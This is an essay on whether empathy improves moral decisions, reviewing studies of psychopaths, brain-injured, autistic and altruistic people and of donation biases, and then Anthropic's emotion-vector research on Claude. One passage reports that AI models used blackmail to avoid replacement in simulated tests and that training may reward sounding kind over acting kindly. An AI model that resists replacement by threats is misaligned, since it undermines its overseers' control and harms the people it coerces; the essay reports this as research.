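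Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions in the Netherlands. Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, as in the switch case, and 14 involved personal harm, as in the footbridge case. In a stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths, which is independent evidence that the psychopaths' emotional reactions were unusually flat. But all three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, and their answers did not differ significantly. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care about the difference.

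Fourteen men are too few to support such a firm conclusion. In eight of the 11 personal dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others, the psychopaths were on average more willing to do the harm. In four the gap was between 20 and 40 per cent. A larger study might have found a real difference.

Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you do it?" rather than whether doing it would be right, and the choice of question seems to matter. Tassy and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students both questions (*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*). Students with stronger psychopathic traits more often said they would do the harm to save more people, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable. In a study of criminal offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, total psychopathy scores had no meaningful relation to moral decisions. The separate parts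 of psychopathy were related to those decisions, but in different ways, which may be one reason why studies that use only the total score disagree.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples with a total of 4,376 participants. It included studies of dilemmas and of how people reason about them, but not studies of moral and conventional rules. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was .14, which means that psychopathy statistically accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in people's judgements. For dilemmas alone the correlation was .16, and a study with 14 psychopaths would usually miss an effect of that size.

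Even .14 may be too high. The correlation was .18 in published studies and only .03 in unpublished ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The results also varied widely across samples. Many samples consisted of students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires, and few of these people would meet a clinician's definition of a psychopath.

Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting utilitarian answers as evidence of a moral deficit. This is questionable when the subject is human welfare, because in these dilemmas the utilitarian answer keeps more people alive. Someone might give it because he doesn't mind killing one person or because he cares about the other five, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which.

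In a separate analysis of what people consider morally relevant, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether an act harms someone. The correlation was −.26 for harm, compared with −.17 for fairness and −.07 for loyalty to one's group. The analysis covered only six studies, and the correlation for harm was not clearly stronger than the others. The result is still a concern, because an official who could recite the rules perfectly but cared a little less about harm might well decide worse about claimants.

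Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 20 psychopathic prisoners and 25 others to judge stories in which a person harmed somebody on purpose, tried to and failed, harmed somebody by accident, or did nothing harmful. The two groups differed only about accidents, which the psychopaths considered more permissible. Young and colleagues suggest that most people judge an accident by weighing the innocent intention against the victim's suffering, and that the suffering affects psychopaths less. If so, reduced empathy does change a judgement, though not obviously for the worse, since many people would say on reflection that a blameless accident isn't wrong. But an official who thought only about intentions might not see that a benefits office that stops a man's payments by accident still owes him the money.

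### Low empathy and harmful conduct

Psychopaths commit more crimes, whatever they think about right and wrong. Harris, Rice and Cormier (1991) found that 77 per cent of psychopathic offenders committed a new violent offence within ten years of release, compared with 21 per cent of other offenders. Lack of empathy may not explain the whole difference, because offenders also score points on Hare's psychopathy checklist for impulsivity and past offending, so the checklist partly predicts crime from earlier crime.

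Studies that measure empathy itself find a much weaker relation. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) combined 106 results from adults, including students, criminals and members of the public. The correlation between empathy and aggression was −.11 overall, −.20 for verbal aggression, −.12 for physical aggression and −.09 for sexual aggression. If empathy and aggression both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −.11 means that about 54 of every 100 people with below-average empathy are more aggressive than average, compared with about 46 of every 100 people with above-average empathy.

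Most of these studies used questionnaires that asked people to describe their own empathy, and callous people may not know or admit that they are callous. Studies with better measures might find a stronger relation. Vachon and colleagues were still surprised that the relation was weak, since many treatment programmes for violent offenders try to increase their empathy.

Later work with children gives similar figures. Across 128 studies of bullying with 187,454 children and adolescents, those who bullied or joined in had somewhat less affective and cognitive empathy, with correlations between −.11 and −.22. But they were no worse at tasks that required working out what someone else was thinking or feeling. In adults, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2021) combined 431 records covering 123,414 people. Nerantzi cites it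 as evidence that psychopathic traits go with reduced affective empathy, and contrasts this with studies that found cognitive empathy intact.

Aggression is also a poor measure of the harm an official can do. She could put the frightened man's letter at the bottom of the pile without raising her voice or breaking a rule, and no study of violence would count it. Low empathy might affect this kind of neglect more than it affects violence, and research on aggression can't rule that out.

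### After damage to the frontal lobes

People with brain injuries offer a different comparison, because most had ordinary emotions and moral education before they were hurt. The region of most interest is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which Damasio and his colleagues studied with the Iowa Gambling Task. Damage there in adulthood can blunt emotions such as compassion and guilt but leave intelligence and knowledge of social rules largely intact.

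In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues compared six patients who had damage on both sides of this region with 12 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six answered impersonal dilemmas much as the others did, but in the hardest personal dilemmas they were more willing to do the harm, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers will not find and kill everyone in hiding. Cima and colleagues used dilemmas from the same set to compare psychopaths with these patients, and did not find the same pattern.

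Six patients is a very small sample, though people with such precise damage are rare. The result suggests that emotion normally contributes to people's reluctance to harm someone directly. It doesn't show that the patients judged worse, because they chose the option in which more people survived. They hadn't become coldly rational either. In a study by Koenigs and Daniel Tranel (2007), seven such patients rejected unfair offers of a share of some money more often than other people did, even though refusing left them with nothing.

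Outside the laboratory, these patients often manage their own affairs badly. Damasio's best-known patient was a businessman he called Elliot, who lost frontal lobe tissue to a tumour and the surgery that followed. Elliot became emotionally numb, took foolish risks and could hardly choose a date for a medical appointment. His case counts against the idea that people decide better without emotion. But the damage affected his emotions in general, not just empathy, and he struggled more with making decisions at all than with considering other people's welfare.

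Damage early in life seems to impair moral judgment and behavior more than damage in adulthood. Eggers reports that Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two patients injured in infancy. As adults they stole, were violent, and judged social dilemmas almost entirely by what they stood to gain or lose. Patients injured as adults usually still know the rules, but these two seemed never to have learned them. This might mean that a child needs emotion to learn morality, as Hoffman would expect. But the two also had trouble planning and learning from consequences, so their history could equally mean that a child needs those abilities.

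### Autism and acting on reasons

Jeanette Kennett's case for moral agency without empathy rests on a comparison between psychopaths and autistic people. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), she reasons roughly as follows:

1. If lack of empathy explained the psychopath's moral indifference, other people with impaired empathy should also be indifferent.
2. Autistic people often have great difficulty imagining what others think and feel.
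3. Yet many are conscientious, worry about having hurt someone, and try hard to do what is right.
4. So something other than lack of empathy must explain the psychopath's indifference.

Her explanation is that psychopaths don't treat any reason as binding, even one that concerns their own future, whereas a conscientious autistic person does. He may work out explicitly what other people need, much as one learns the customs of a foreign country, and then hold himself to principles he thinks apply to everyone. An official who reasons this way might not infer from three apologies that the claimant is ashamed, but she would see that the office gave no notice, and it would bother her until somebody corrected it.

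Kennett's argument is weakest where it infers a lack of empathy from difficulty with imagining other minds. Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith (2008) replied that autistic people may have trouble with cognitive empathy while still being distressed by others' distress. If the official feels sorry for the man as soon as somebody explains that he is frightened, her motive could be concern after all. Kennett's examples show that a person can be conscientious without reading others easily, but not that reason alone would move a person who felt nothing for anybody.

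Later research also casts doubt on how far autism reduces empathy. Kinnaird and colleagues (2019) estimated that about half of autistic people, compared with about 5 per cent of others, have alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. Geoffrey Bird, Tania Singer and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of autistic and non-autistic people while someone close to them received painful stimulation. People with more alexithymia had weaker responses in the anterior insula. After the researchers accounted for alexithymia, autism made no further difference to this response.

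The same distinction affects moral judgement. In a small study by Indrajeet Patil and colleagues (2016), autistic adults answered emotionally demanding dilemmas much as other people did, but only because two tendencies cancelled out. Autistic traits were associated with more personal distress and less willingness to harm one person to save several, while alexithymia was associated with less empathic concern and more willingness. Had Patil's team not considered alexithymia, they might have found no difference and concluded that neither trait affects judgement. Nerantzi mentions more recent research suggesting that alexithymia may also account for some of psychopaths' lack of empathy.

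Experiments on autistic people's conduct are scarcer, but one fits Kennett's account well. Keise Izuma and colleagues (2011) gave people repeated chances to donate money to charity, sometimes with an observer in the room. Non-autistic people gave more when someone was watching, while autistic people gave about the same either way. Each group had only about ten people, and indifference to reputation isn't the same as generosity. Still, treating people the same whether or not anyone is watching would be a useful trait in a public official.

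### People who give a kidney to a stranger

The neuroscientist Abigail Marsh has approached the question by studying unusually altruistic people, those who had major surgery to give a kidney to a stranger. If empathy does not affect how people act, there is no reason to expect these donors to have more of it than others.

Marsh and colleagues (2014) compared 19 donors with 20 similar people who had not donated. The donors' right amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps people respond to fear, was larger and reacted more strongly to frightened faces. Studies of psychopathy tend to find the reverse. Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and colleagues (2018) applied painful pressure to 25 donors and 27 other people, who also watched a stranger undergo it. The donors' brain responses to the stranger's pain were more like their responses to their own pain than was the case for the other participants.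 This comes close to affective empathy as Prinz defines it.

These results count against the claim that affective empathy is always too weak or too partial to do much good, because the donors made a serious sacrifice for strangers. But the researchers tested the donors after the operation, so they can't be sure the differences existed before it. A brain response also doesn't show why someone donated. The American investor Zell Kravinsky explained his donation with arithmetic. He had read that the operation carried a 1 in 4,000 risk of death, and he said refusing would mean valuing his life at 4,000 times a stranger's.

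Paige Amormino, Marsh and a colleague (2022) compared the moral views of 61 kidney donors with those of 58 other people. Donors cared more about harm, but not more about fairness, loyalty or the other moral concerns in the survey. They agreed more strongly that people should help strangers as much as those close to them, but they were no more willing to hurt one person for the benefit of many. Psychopathic traits go with less concern about harm and, at least in some studies, with more willingness to hurt one person for the benefit of many. So "utilitarian" covers both impartial concern for strangers, which can lead people to donate a kidney, and willingness to harm some people to help others, and these attitudes differ greatly for the claimant.

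### Are AI systems like psychopaths?

Newspapers often call AI systems psychopaths, and Christov-Moore and colleagues make a similar comparison when they warn about sociopathic machines. Nerantzi, a legal scholar at the European University Institute, develops the comparison in more detail. She argues that emotions such as guilt and compassion help people to recognise wrongs and avoid committing them. Psychopaths and AI agents both lack these emotions, but both are instrumentally rational, meaning that they can find effective ways to reach their goals. Such an agent will do whatever serves its goal, whether or not it hurts anyone. For example, a program whose only goal is to win at chess might blackmail its opponent.

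Nerantzi mainly asks whether the law should hold such agents responsible, and she doesn't claim that psychopaths and AI systems are alike in every way. She accepts that AI systems are not human and that there isn't enough evidence to call them conscious. A psychopath could in principle feel guilt but doesn't, whereas on her view a machine can't feel anything. These differences don't matter if the comparison is only meant to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. But people also use it to predict that machines will behave badly, and it has several weaknesses as a basis for that prediction.

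Psychopathy usually involves impulsiveness, and much of the harm that psychopathic offenders do is reckless and often bad for them too. Nerantzi therefore limits the comparison to "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but controlled enough to succeed in business. This is reasonable, but it leaves her with less evidence, because one of the main findings she cites comes from Blair's study of patients in secure hospitals. Those patients had difficulty telling moral rules from conventional ones, a result that did not reappear in the larger forced-choice study.

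Psychopaths also want things for themselves. Nerantzi describes both psychopaths and AI agents as calculating their own interest, but she defines the agents as pursuing goals that somebody has assigned to them. The difference isn't absolute, because training can produce behaviour that looks self-interested. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes used blackmail in simulated offices when they faced replacement. This behaviour resembles Nerantzi's chess example and is a good reason to worry, but Anthropic found it by observing the models rather than inferring it from their lack of feeling.

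Psychopaths also differ from language models in having had a human upbringing. A psychopath grew up among people who cried when he hurt them and told him why it was wrong. He still became callous, which is evidence that the usual ways of teaching concern don't work on him. A language model had no such upbringing, so its lack of feeling isn't evidence that it failed to learn from one. It was trained on human writing that includes a great deal about why hurting others is wrong. It is uncertain whether this gives the model anything like concern, and we can't infer the answer from the psychopath's history.

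Finally, developers shape a language model's conduct in post-training. Nerantzi has in mind agents that choose whatever action best achieves a given goal. A language model is not simply an agent of this kind, though developers can build such agents from one. Developers can reward the model for mentioning the missing notice, asking whether the claimant has enough to eat, or refusing to draft a threatening letter, then test it on thousands of cases to see whether the training worked. Nobody can train and test a psychopath this way. The training can still fail or make a model's conduct worse.

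Nerantzi suspects that psychopaths and AI systems frighten people partly because both can fake emotions they lack. Post-training creates this resemblance by rewarding models for replies that sound kind, since a model could learn to sound kind without learning to treat anyone better. A parole board faces the same problem with a psychopath who has learned to say he is sorry, so it does better to look at what he has done since his last hearing.

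## Whether empathy sends help to the wrong people

One way to test whether empathy improves decisions is to study people with unusually little of it. Another is to raise or lower empathy in ordinary people and see whom they help.

### A place on a waiting list

*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995) reports two experiments of this kind. In one, Batson and his colleagues played students a recorded interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was waiting for a charity to pay for an expensive drug that would make the rest of her life more comfortable. (Sheri and the charity were fictitious.) The experimenters asked some students to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Each student could then move Sheri off the waiting list and into a group that would get help immediately. The students knew that this would make other children wait longer,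 and that those children were ahead of her because they needed the drug more, had waited longer or had less time to live.

Seventy-three per cent of the students who had imagined Sheri's feelings moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of those who had listened objectively. Empathy can't be the only cause of the unfairness, since a third of the detached students also moved her up. The students heard an interview with Sheri but none with the children she would displace, so the experiment shows what people do when they empathise with one claimant, but not what they would do if they empathised with all of them.

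It is also unclear which group was behaving normally. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, William McAuliffe and colleagues (2020) combined results from many experiments that used such instructions. Telling people to stay objective reduced their concern compared with no instructions, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings did not reliably increase it. If the same was true of Batson's students, most people who heard about Sheri would have moved her up the list without being encouraged to empathise.

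In the other experiment, students acted as supervisors and assigned other participants to more or less pleasant tasks. Those who empathised with one worker were more likely to favour that worker instead of choosing fairly, even though they agreed with the other students that favouring someone was less fair and less moral. Whether favouring a person one cares about is always an error is a separate question.

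### One hungry child or three million

Bloom and other critics of empathy also point to the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one described person than to a group known only by numbers. The best-known evidence comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The researchers paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

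These letters differed in several ways. Rokia had a face and a name, but she was also a single child whose life a donor might hope to change, while $5 makes no visible difference to three million. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had tried to isolate the effect of identity in a field experiment. They asked people to help pay for a needy family's house and told them either that the charity had already chosen the family or that it would choose one later. Donors learned nothing about the family in either case, but they gave more when it had already been chosen.

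Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested whether identifying victims increases donations to a group as it does to a single person. They asked 247 Israeli students how much they would give towards a drug that cost 1.5 million shekels and would save either one sick child or eight. Some students learned only that the children were ill, and others were also given some or all of their ages, names and pictures. For a single child, the average offer was 47 shekels without these details and 84 with all of them, and only the version with a picture raised offers significantly. For the eight children, the average was about 44 shekels both with no details and with all of them. In a later experiment, students also reported the most distress when the victim was a single identified child. Kogut and Ritov did not try to separate distress on the child's behalf from personal distress,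 so it is unclear whether these students wanted to help the child or to feel better themselves.

If the effect were as large as these experiments suggest, an official who read forty-one letters would have good reason to distrust her reaction to the most vivid one. Later evidence suggests a much smaller effect. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a study of the same effect in language models, reports their average as d = 0.10 for a single identified victim and near zero for identified groups. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual donations vary. If donations follow a bell curve, a d of 0.10 means that a random donor who saw the identified victim would give more than a random donor who didn't about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no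 effect.

Even this estimate may be too high. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that corrects for journals' preference for positive results, and the average effect fell almost to zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this method can pull real effects towards zero, so a result near zero doesn't prove that there is no effect.

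That objection doesn't apply to Maier and colleagues' new experiment. They published their plan in advance, adapted two of the experiments by Small and colleagues, and found no identifiable victim effect. Their margin of error allows an effect of roughly d = 0.11, so the result is compatible with Lee and Feeley's small average but not with a gap like the one between $2.83 and $1.17, which was most of a standard deviation. However, the donations were hypothetical, and people may respond differently when giving their own money.

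Kogut and Ritov's result did not replicate either. When other researchers repeated their second experiment with 1,835 Americans, a picture and a name made no difference to how much people said they would give, whether there was one child or eight. Here too the donations were hypothetical, and many people chose the maximum of $5, which may have hidden some differences.

Identifying a victim probably has a small effect on donations in most appeals, and possibly none. Famous cases still need explaining, such as the more than $700,000 that Americans sent for "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. But her rescue was also a running news story with an obvious possible happy ending, and we can't infer from her case how much people would have given to an equally famous group.

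### When there are more victims

"Compassion fade" is a decline in feeling and giving as the number of victims rises. In an experiment by Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues, some Swedish students could donate to Rokia, some to a boy called Moussa, and some to both. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Experiments in Giving* (2010), the students who could help both gave less than those who could help only one. Västfjäll's team also found that as the number of children rose from one to two to eight, people reported less positive feeling and a muscle used in smiling became less active.

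Compassion fade may depend on how much people already care about the cause. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found it in appeals to help animals, but only among people who were not environmentalists. People already committed to a cause may not need to see a single appealing animal to be moved to give.

Maier and colleagues suggest that the evidence fits scope insensitivity, where people give the same amount however many children need help, better than compassion fade, where they give less to two children than to one. In the larger replication of Kogut and Ritov, for example, people offered about $3 on average whether one child was ill or eight. Giving the same amount is less striking than giving less, but it is still hard to justify. The drug cost the same in both stories, so every dollar towards saving eight children did eight times as much good. The $5 limit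 doesn't justify it either, since most donors gave less than that.

In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) showed 460 people one of three videos about hunger in Somalia, each about five and a half minutes long. One told the stories of individuals and families, one presented charts and statistics, and one alternated between the two. Viewers could then donate any part of a $2 bonus. They gave an average of $1.02 after the stories, $0.86 after the data and $0.75 after the video that combined them.

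Only the gap between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that stories raise more money than numbers, and better evidence that adding numbers to stories can reduce giving. The mixed video also switched between stories and numbers several times, and viewers may have found it disjointed. Viewers who felt more upset tended to give more, but so did those who felt more morally responsible for helping. Most of the feelings viewers reported did not differ clearly across the three videos.

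### Weaker empathy for outsiders

The evidence that people feel less for outsiders is stronger. In *Neural Responses to Ingroup and Outgroup Members' Suffering Predict Individual Differences in Costly Helping* (2010), Grit Hein, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned the brains of football fans who were watching supporters of their own team and of a rival team receive painful shocks. A fan could spare the other man some of the pain by taking part of it himself. The fans helped supporters of their own team more often, and their anterior insula responded more strongly to those supporters' pain. The stronger a fan's response, the more likely he was to help. The sample was small, but the study measured both the fans' feeling for others and their willingness to take pain for them.

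In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (2017), Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe studied groups with more at stake, including Americans' attitudes to Arabs and Hungarians' attitudes to Muslim refugees. People who felt much more empathy for their own group than for the other were less willing to help the outsiders and more willing to let them come to harm. This gap in empathy predicted their responses better than how empathic they were in general. A benefits office that wanted a fair official should therefore care more about how evenly she spreads her empathy than about how much she has. These results are correlations, and hostility to outsiders could cause both the gap and the unwillingness to help.

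The large American replication that found no identified victim effect did find a bias against outsiders. People offered less to sick children who had Russian names and were described as Russian than to those described as American (d = 0.24), and reported less concern for them (d = 0.23). They offered children described as American about as much as children of no stated nationality. This could mean that they penalized foreigners rather than favored Americans, or that they assumed any child was American unless told otherwise.

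Broader research on behaviour supports this. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet et al., 2014) combined 212 results, mostly from games played for money, and found that people cooperated more with members of their own group (d = 0.32). Some of this is unrelated to empathy, since people may also expect their own group to return the favour. But of the biases in this section, favouring one's own group has the broadest support.

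The gap can narrow. *How Learning Shapes the Empathic Brain* (Hein et al., 2016) found that people's brains responded more strongly to the pain of outsiders after an outsider had unexpectedly helped them. Vivid detail may also help outsiders. In three experiments on psychological distance, people became less willing to help victims who seemed further away, but only if the victims were unidentified. If that result holds up, a photograph might lead an official to consider somebody she would otherwise have overlooked, though the other findings on identification are a reason for caution.

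### What happens when people stop and think

If feeling distorts giving, the obvious remedy is to make people think. Small and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. In one experiment, some people first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Another experiment added the statistics to Rokia's letter. In a third, some people solved arithmetic problems before they read the letter, while others described their feelings about words such as "baby". The average donations, out of $5, were as follows:

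| What donors did or saw first | To Rokia | To victims described by statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Only one kind of description | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Rokia's story with the statistics | $1.43 | – |
| Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Arithmetic problems | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Each method cut donations to Rokia by 40 to 52 per cent, but neither the lesson nor the arithmetic clearly increased donations to the many victims. People became more consistent by giving less to the child they had favoured. Small and colleagues worried that readers of the lesson might have taken "more" to mean "too much", so in a further experiment half the lessons said that people react *less* to statistics. The wording made no significant difference.

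Their explanation is that thinking can weaken existing sympathy but can't easily create it. People who do sums before reading about Rokia may discount the sympathy they feel, while people reading about three million children feel little sympathy to discount. Loewenstein and Small (2007) describe helping more generally as an interaction between sympathy, which makes people care but is erratic, and deliberation, which is more rational but doesn't make them care.

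The strength of this evidence is uncertain. Each condition had only about 30 to 50 people. Maier and colleagues also tried the lesson and the added statistics, but found no sign that either changed giving, and there was no effect for either to remove. However, their donations were hypothetical, and Lee-Robbins and Adar found that real donations fell when a video mixed data with personal stories.

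Thinking doesn't always make people less generous. Small and colleagues cite a study by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2002) in which people decided whether patients with AIDS deserved subsidised drugs. When another task occupied their attention, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness. With time to think, liberals helped those patients as much as the others, but conservatives still gave them less. Thinking seems to help most when a person's first reaction is unsympathetic and conflicts with a principle they hold.

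*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had given an organ to a stranger with "effective altruists", who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, and with members of the public. The organ donors tended to have more empathy and the effective altruists were better at reasoning, but empathy and reasoning ability each independently predicted more impartial and effective giving. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that empathy is mainly a source of bias. The findings are correlations, and the first two groups had already done unusual things for strangers, so the study may not show how an ordinary donor's giving would change with more empathy or better reasoning.

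### A fixed budget and one that can shrink

Whether removing a bias is good depends on what happens to the total amount of help. Suppose the benefits office has a hardship fund of £10,000 and ten claimants who are equally badly off. The first £1,000 a claimant receives goes on food and arrears, and each £100 of it adds one point of welfare. After that, it takes £500 to add a point.

The official is moved by one claimant's letter. She gives him £5,500 and each of the other nine £500. He gains 10 points from the first £1,000 and 9 from the remaining £4,500, and the others gain 5 points each:

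19 + (9 × 5) = 64

If she had ignored the letter and given everyone £1,000, the total would have been:

10 × 10 = 100

The money is the same in both cases, so removing the bias adds 36 points. Only the man with the letter is worse off. Sheri's waiting list is similar, because giving her a place means another child doesn't get it.

Now suppose that the office has no fund, and a charity has to raise the money from the public. It prints the man's letter and photograph, and donors give £10,000. They ask for £5,500 of it to go to him, and the charity divides the rest equally among the others, so the total is again 64 points. The next month, the charity faces ten claimants in the same situation, but a consultant persuades it to publish statistics instead. Donors no longer favour anyone, and the charity divides their money equally. But they give only £5,000, so each claimant gets £500:

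10 × 5 = 50

After the charity removes the bias, its claimants are worse off by 14 points, because the man who had a photograph gets far less and the nine who had none get the same as before.

Total welfare is the amount donated multiplied by the welfare each pound produces. Fairer division raises the welfare from each £100 from 0.64 points to 1, so it increases total welfare as long as donations stay above £6,400, which is 36 per cent less than the charity raises now. In the experiment with the lesson, donations to Rokia fell by 52 per cent. A fall that large would leave the charity with £4,800 and its claimants with 48 points. If Maier and colleagues are right, donors would give about the same in response to either appeal, and the charity would lose little by printing the statistics.

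Small and colleagues similarly suggest that favouring identified victims may be a "second best" arrangement. Money spent on Baby Jessica could have saved more lives elsewhere, but donors might have kept much of it if they hadn't heard her story. Charities avoid this trade-off by using a poster child to raise money for a general cause. If the charity in the example printed the man's photograph, still raised £10,000 and divided it equally, its claimants would gain the full 100 points.

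This only works if donors will accept the division. An honest appeal has to tell them that the man will get a tenth of the money, and the Swedish students gave less when they learned that their donation would go to two children instead of one. The charity would still do better than with its first appeal if donations stayed above £6,400, but it would have to try the new appeal to find out whether they would.

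Many real budgets fall between the two examples. The official can't spend more than the hardship fund contains, but she can work late on a file, telephone a landlord, or tell her manager that the fund is too small. If she felt nothing for the claimants, she might divide the £10,000 perfectly but never ask for a larger fund.

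## Whether a machine can do empathy's work without feeling

When the official reads the letter from the man whose payments stopped, her empathy makes her notice that he needs help, gives her some sense of how badly, makes his need count when she decides, and gets her to pick up the telephone. A language model might do all of these things without feeling anything, or only some of them. Researchers can check this more directly in a model than in a person, because they can measure its internal activity while it reads and change that activity to see what happens.

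### How Anthropic extracted 171 emotion patterns

The most detailed study of this kind comes from Anthropic, which examined its own model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns that correspond to emotions. As a model reads, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of layers. A pattern is a particular combination of these numbers. The researchers extracted the patterns in five steps:

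1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding".
2. They had Claude write short stories in which a character felt each emotion. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, so each emotion had 1,200.
3. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, starting about 50 words in, when the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This left what was distinctive about fear, for example.
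5. They removed the main patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

This gave them a vector for each emotion, a list of numbers that they could compare with the model's activations on any new text. A vector was more active when it matched the activations more closely. Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had similar vectors.

### Noticing need and estimating its severity

Sofroniew and colleagues then wrote messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. In one, a user had been out of work for 18 months, had spent his savings and had just received an eviction notice. The vectors generally responded to the suggested emotions, so the model can apparently detect this kind of need from the facts alone.

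To test whether the vectors also reflect how serious a situation is, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who said he had taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active.

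In another version, the user said he felt great and asked for help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when he had taken 8,000 milligrams than when he had taken 1,000, but only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. The vector must have been responding to his situation, as sympathy does on Smith's account, rather than reflecting his mood, which was cheerful.

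The researchers also wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings should differ from the tone of a good reply. The "loving" vector, by contrast, rose sharply between the end of the message and the start of the reply in all eight. It rose both for a user who had ignored chest pains for weeks and for one who had just learned that honey never spoils, so it looks more like a general readiness to be kind than a response to need.

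The eight messages also suggest that the model's activity resembles empathic concern more than affective empathy. Emotion vector activity at the end of the user's message was only weakly correlated with activity just before the reply (0.11), but activity just before the reply was strongly correlated with activity in the reply itself (0.87). The model was preparing its own response instead of repeating the user's emotion.

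A study that has not yet been peer reviewed suggests the same. According to UA.News' *Signal resembling pain found in 25 AI models*, relaying a Fortune report, the philosopher Leonard Dung and two colleagues isolated a "pain vector" in models from five companies. It became stronger when a user insulted the model or kept rejecting its work, but descriptions of a user's suffering activated signals associated with fear and negative emotion. The kidney donors' brains, by contrast, showed something closer to shared pain. Dung and his colleagues stress that their results don't prove that AI can feel anything.

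### What the vectors might be instead

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how much of this evidence requires a language model. It used static word vectors, an older tool that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The researchers averaged these lists over stories about twelve emotions, written under instructions not to name the emotion. The averages identified the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of the stories, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. Stories about frightened characters may simply use different words from stories about happy ones. Reading an emotion from Claude's activations therefore doesn't show that Claude represents fear in any deeper way than a list of word associations does.

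This is a stronger objection to how the vectors were extracted than to the Tylenol test. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 would barely alter an average over a whole message, and averaging could not determine that the larger dose was dangerous. The objection also doesn't explain what happens when researchers strengthen a vector.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises a different objection, that the method used by Sofroniew and colleagues can't separate emotions from the situations that usually go with them. Stories about fear usually contain danger, so the "afraid" vector might represent danger instead of fear. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge a narrower problem, that details of the settings may have affected their vectors. Their method would also miss anything in the model that doesn't line up with one of the 171 words.

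This objection matters less than it seems for decisions about welfare. The official needs to know whether the man is in danger, and she could learn that at least as well from a pattern that represented danger as from one that represented fear. The objection matters more to a developer who hopes to make a model safer by keeping it calm, because the developer might be changing how the model represents the situation instead of how it reacts.

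*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts the findings but describes them as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. Persistence, for one, seems to be missing. An official who read the man's letter in the morning may still be worried about him at lunch. The vectors follow the emotion relevant to the current passage, and when Claude is writing a story, they follow the character's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, although the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation.

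Anthropic's researchers use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on these internal representations. They do not claim that Claude experiences anything. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see Claude, and outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations to repeat the work.

### Whether the vectors affect choices

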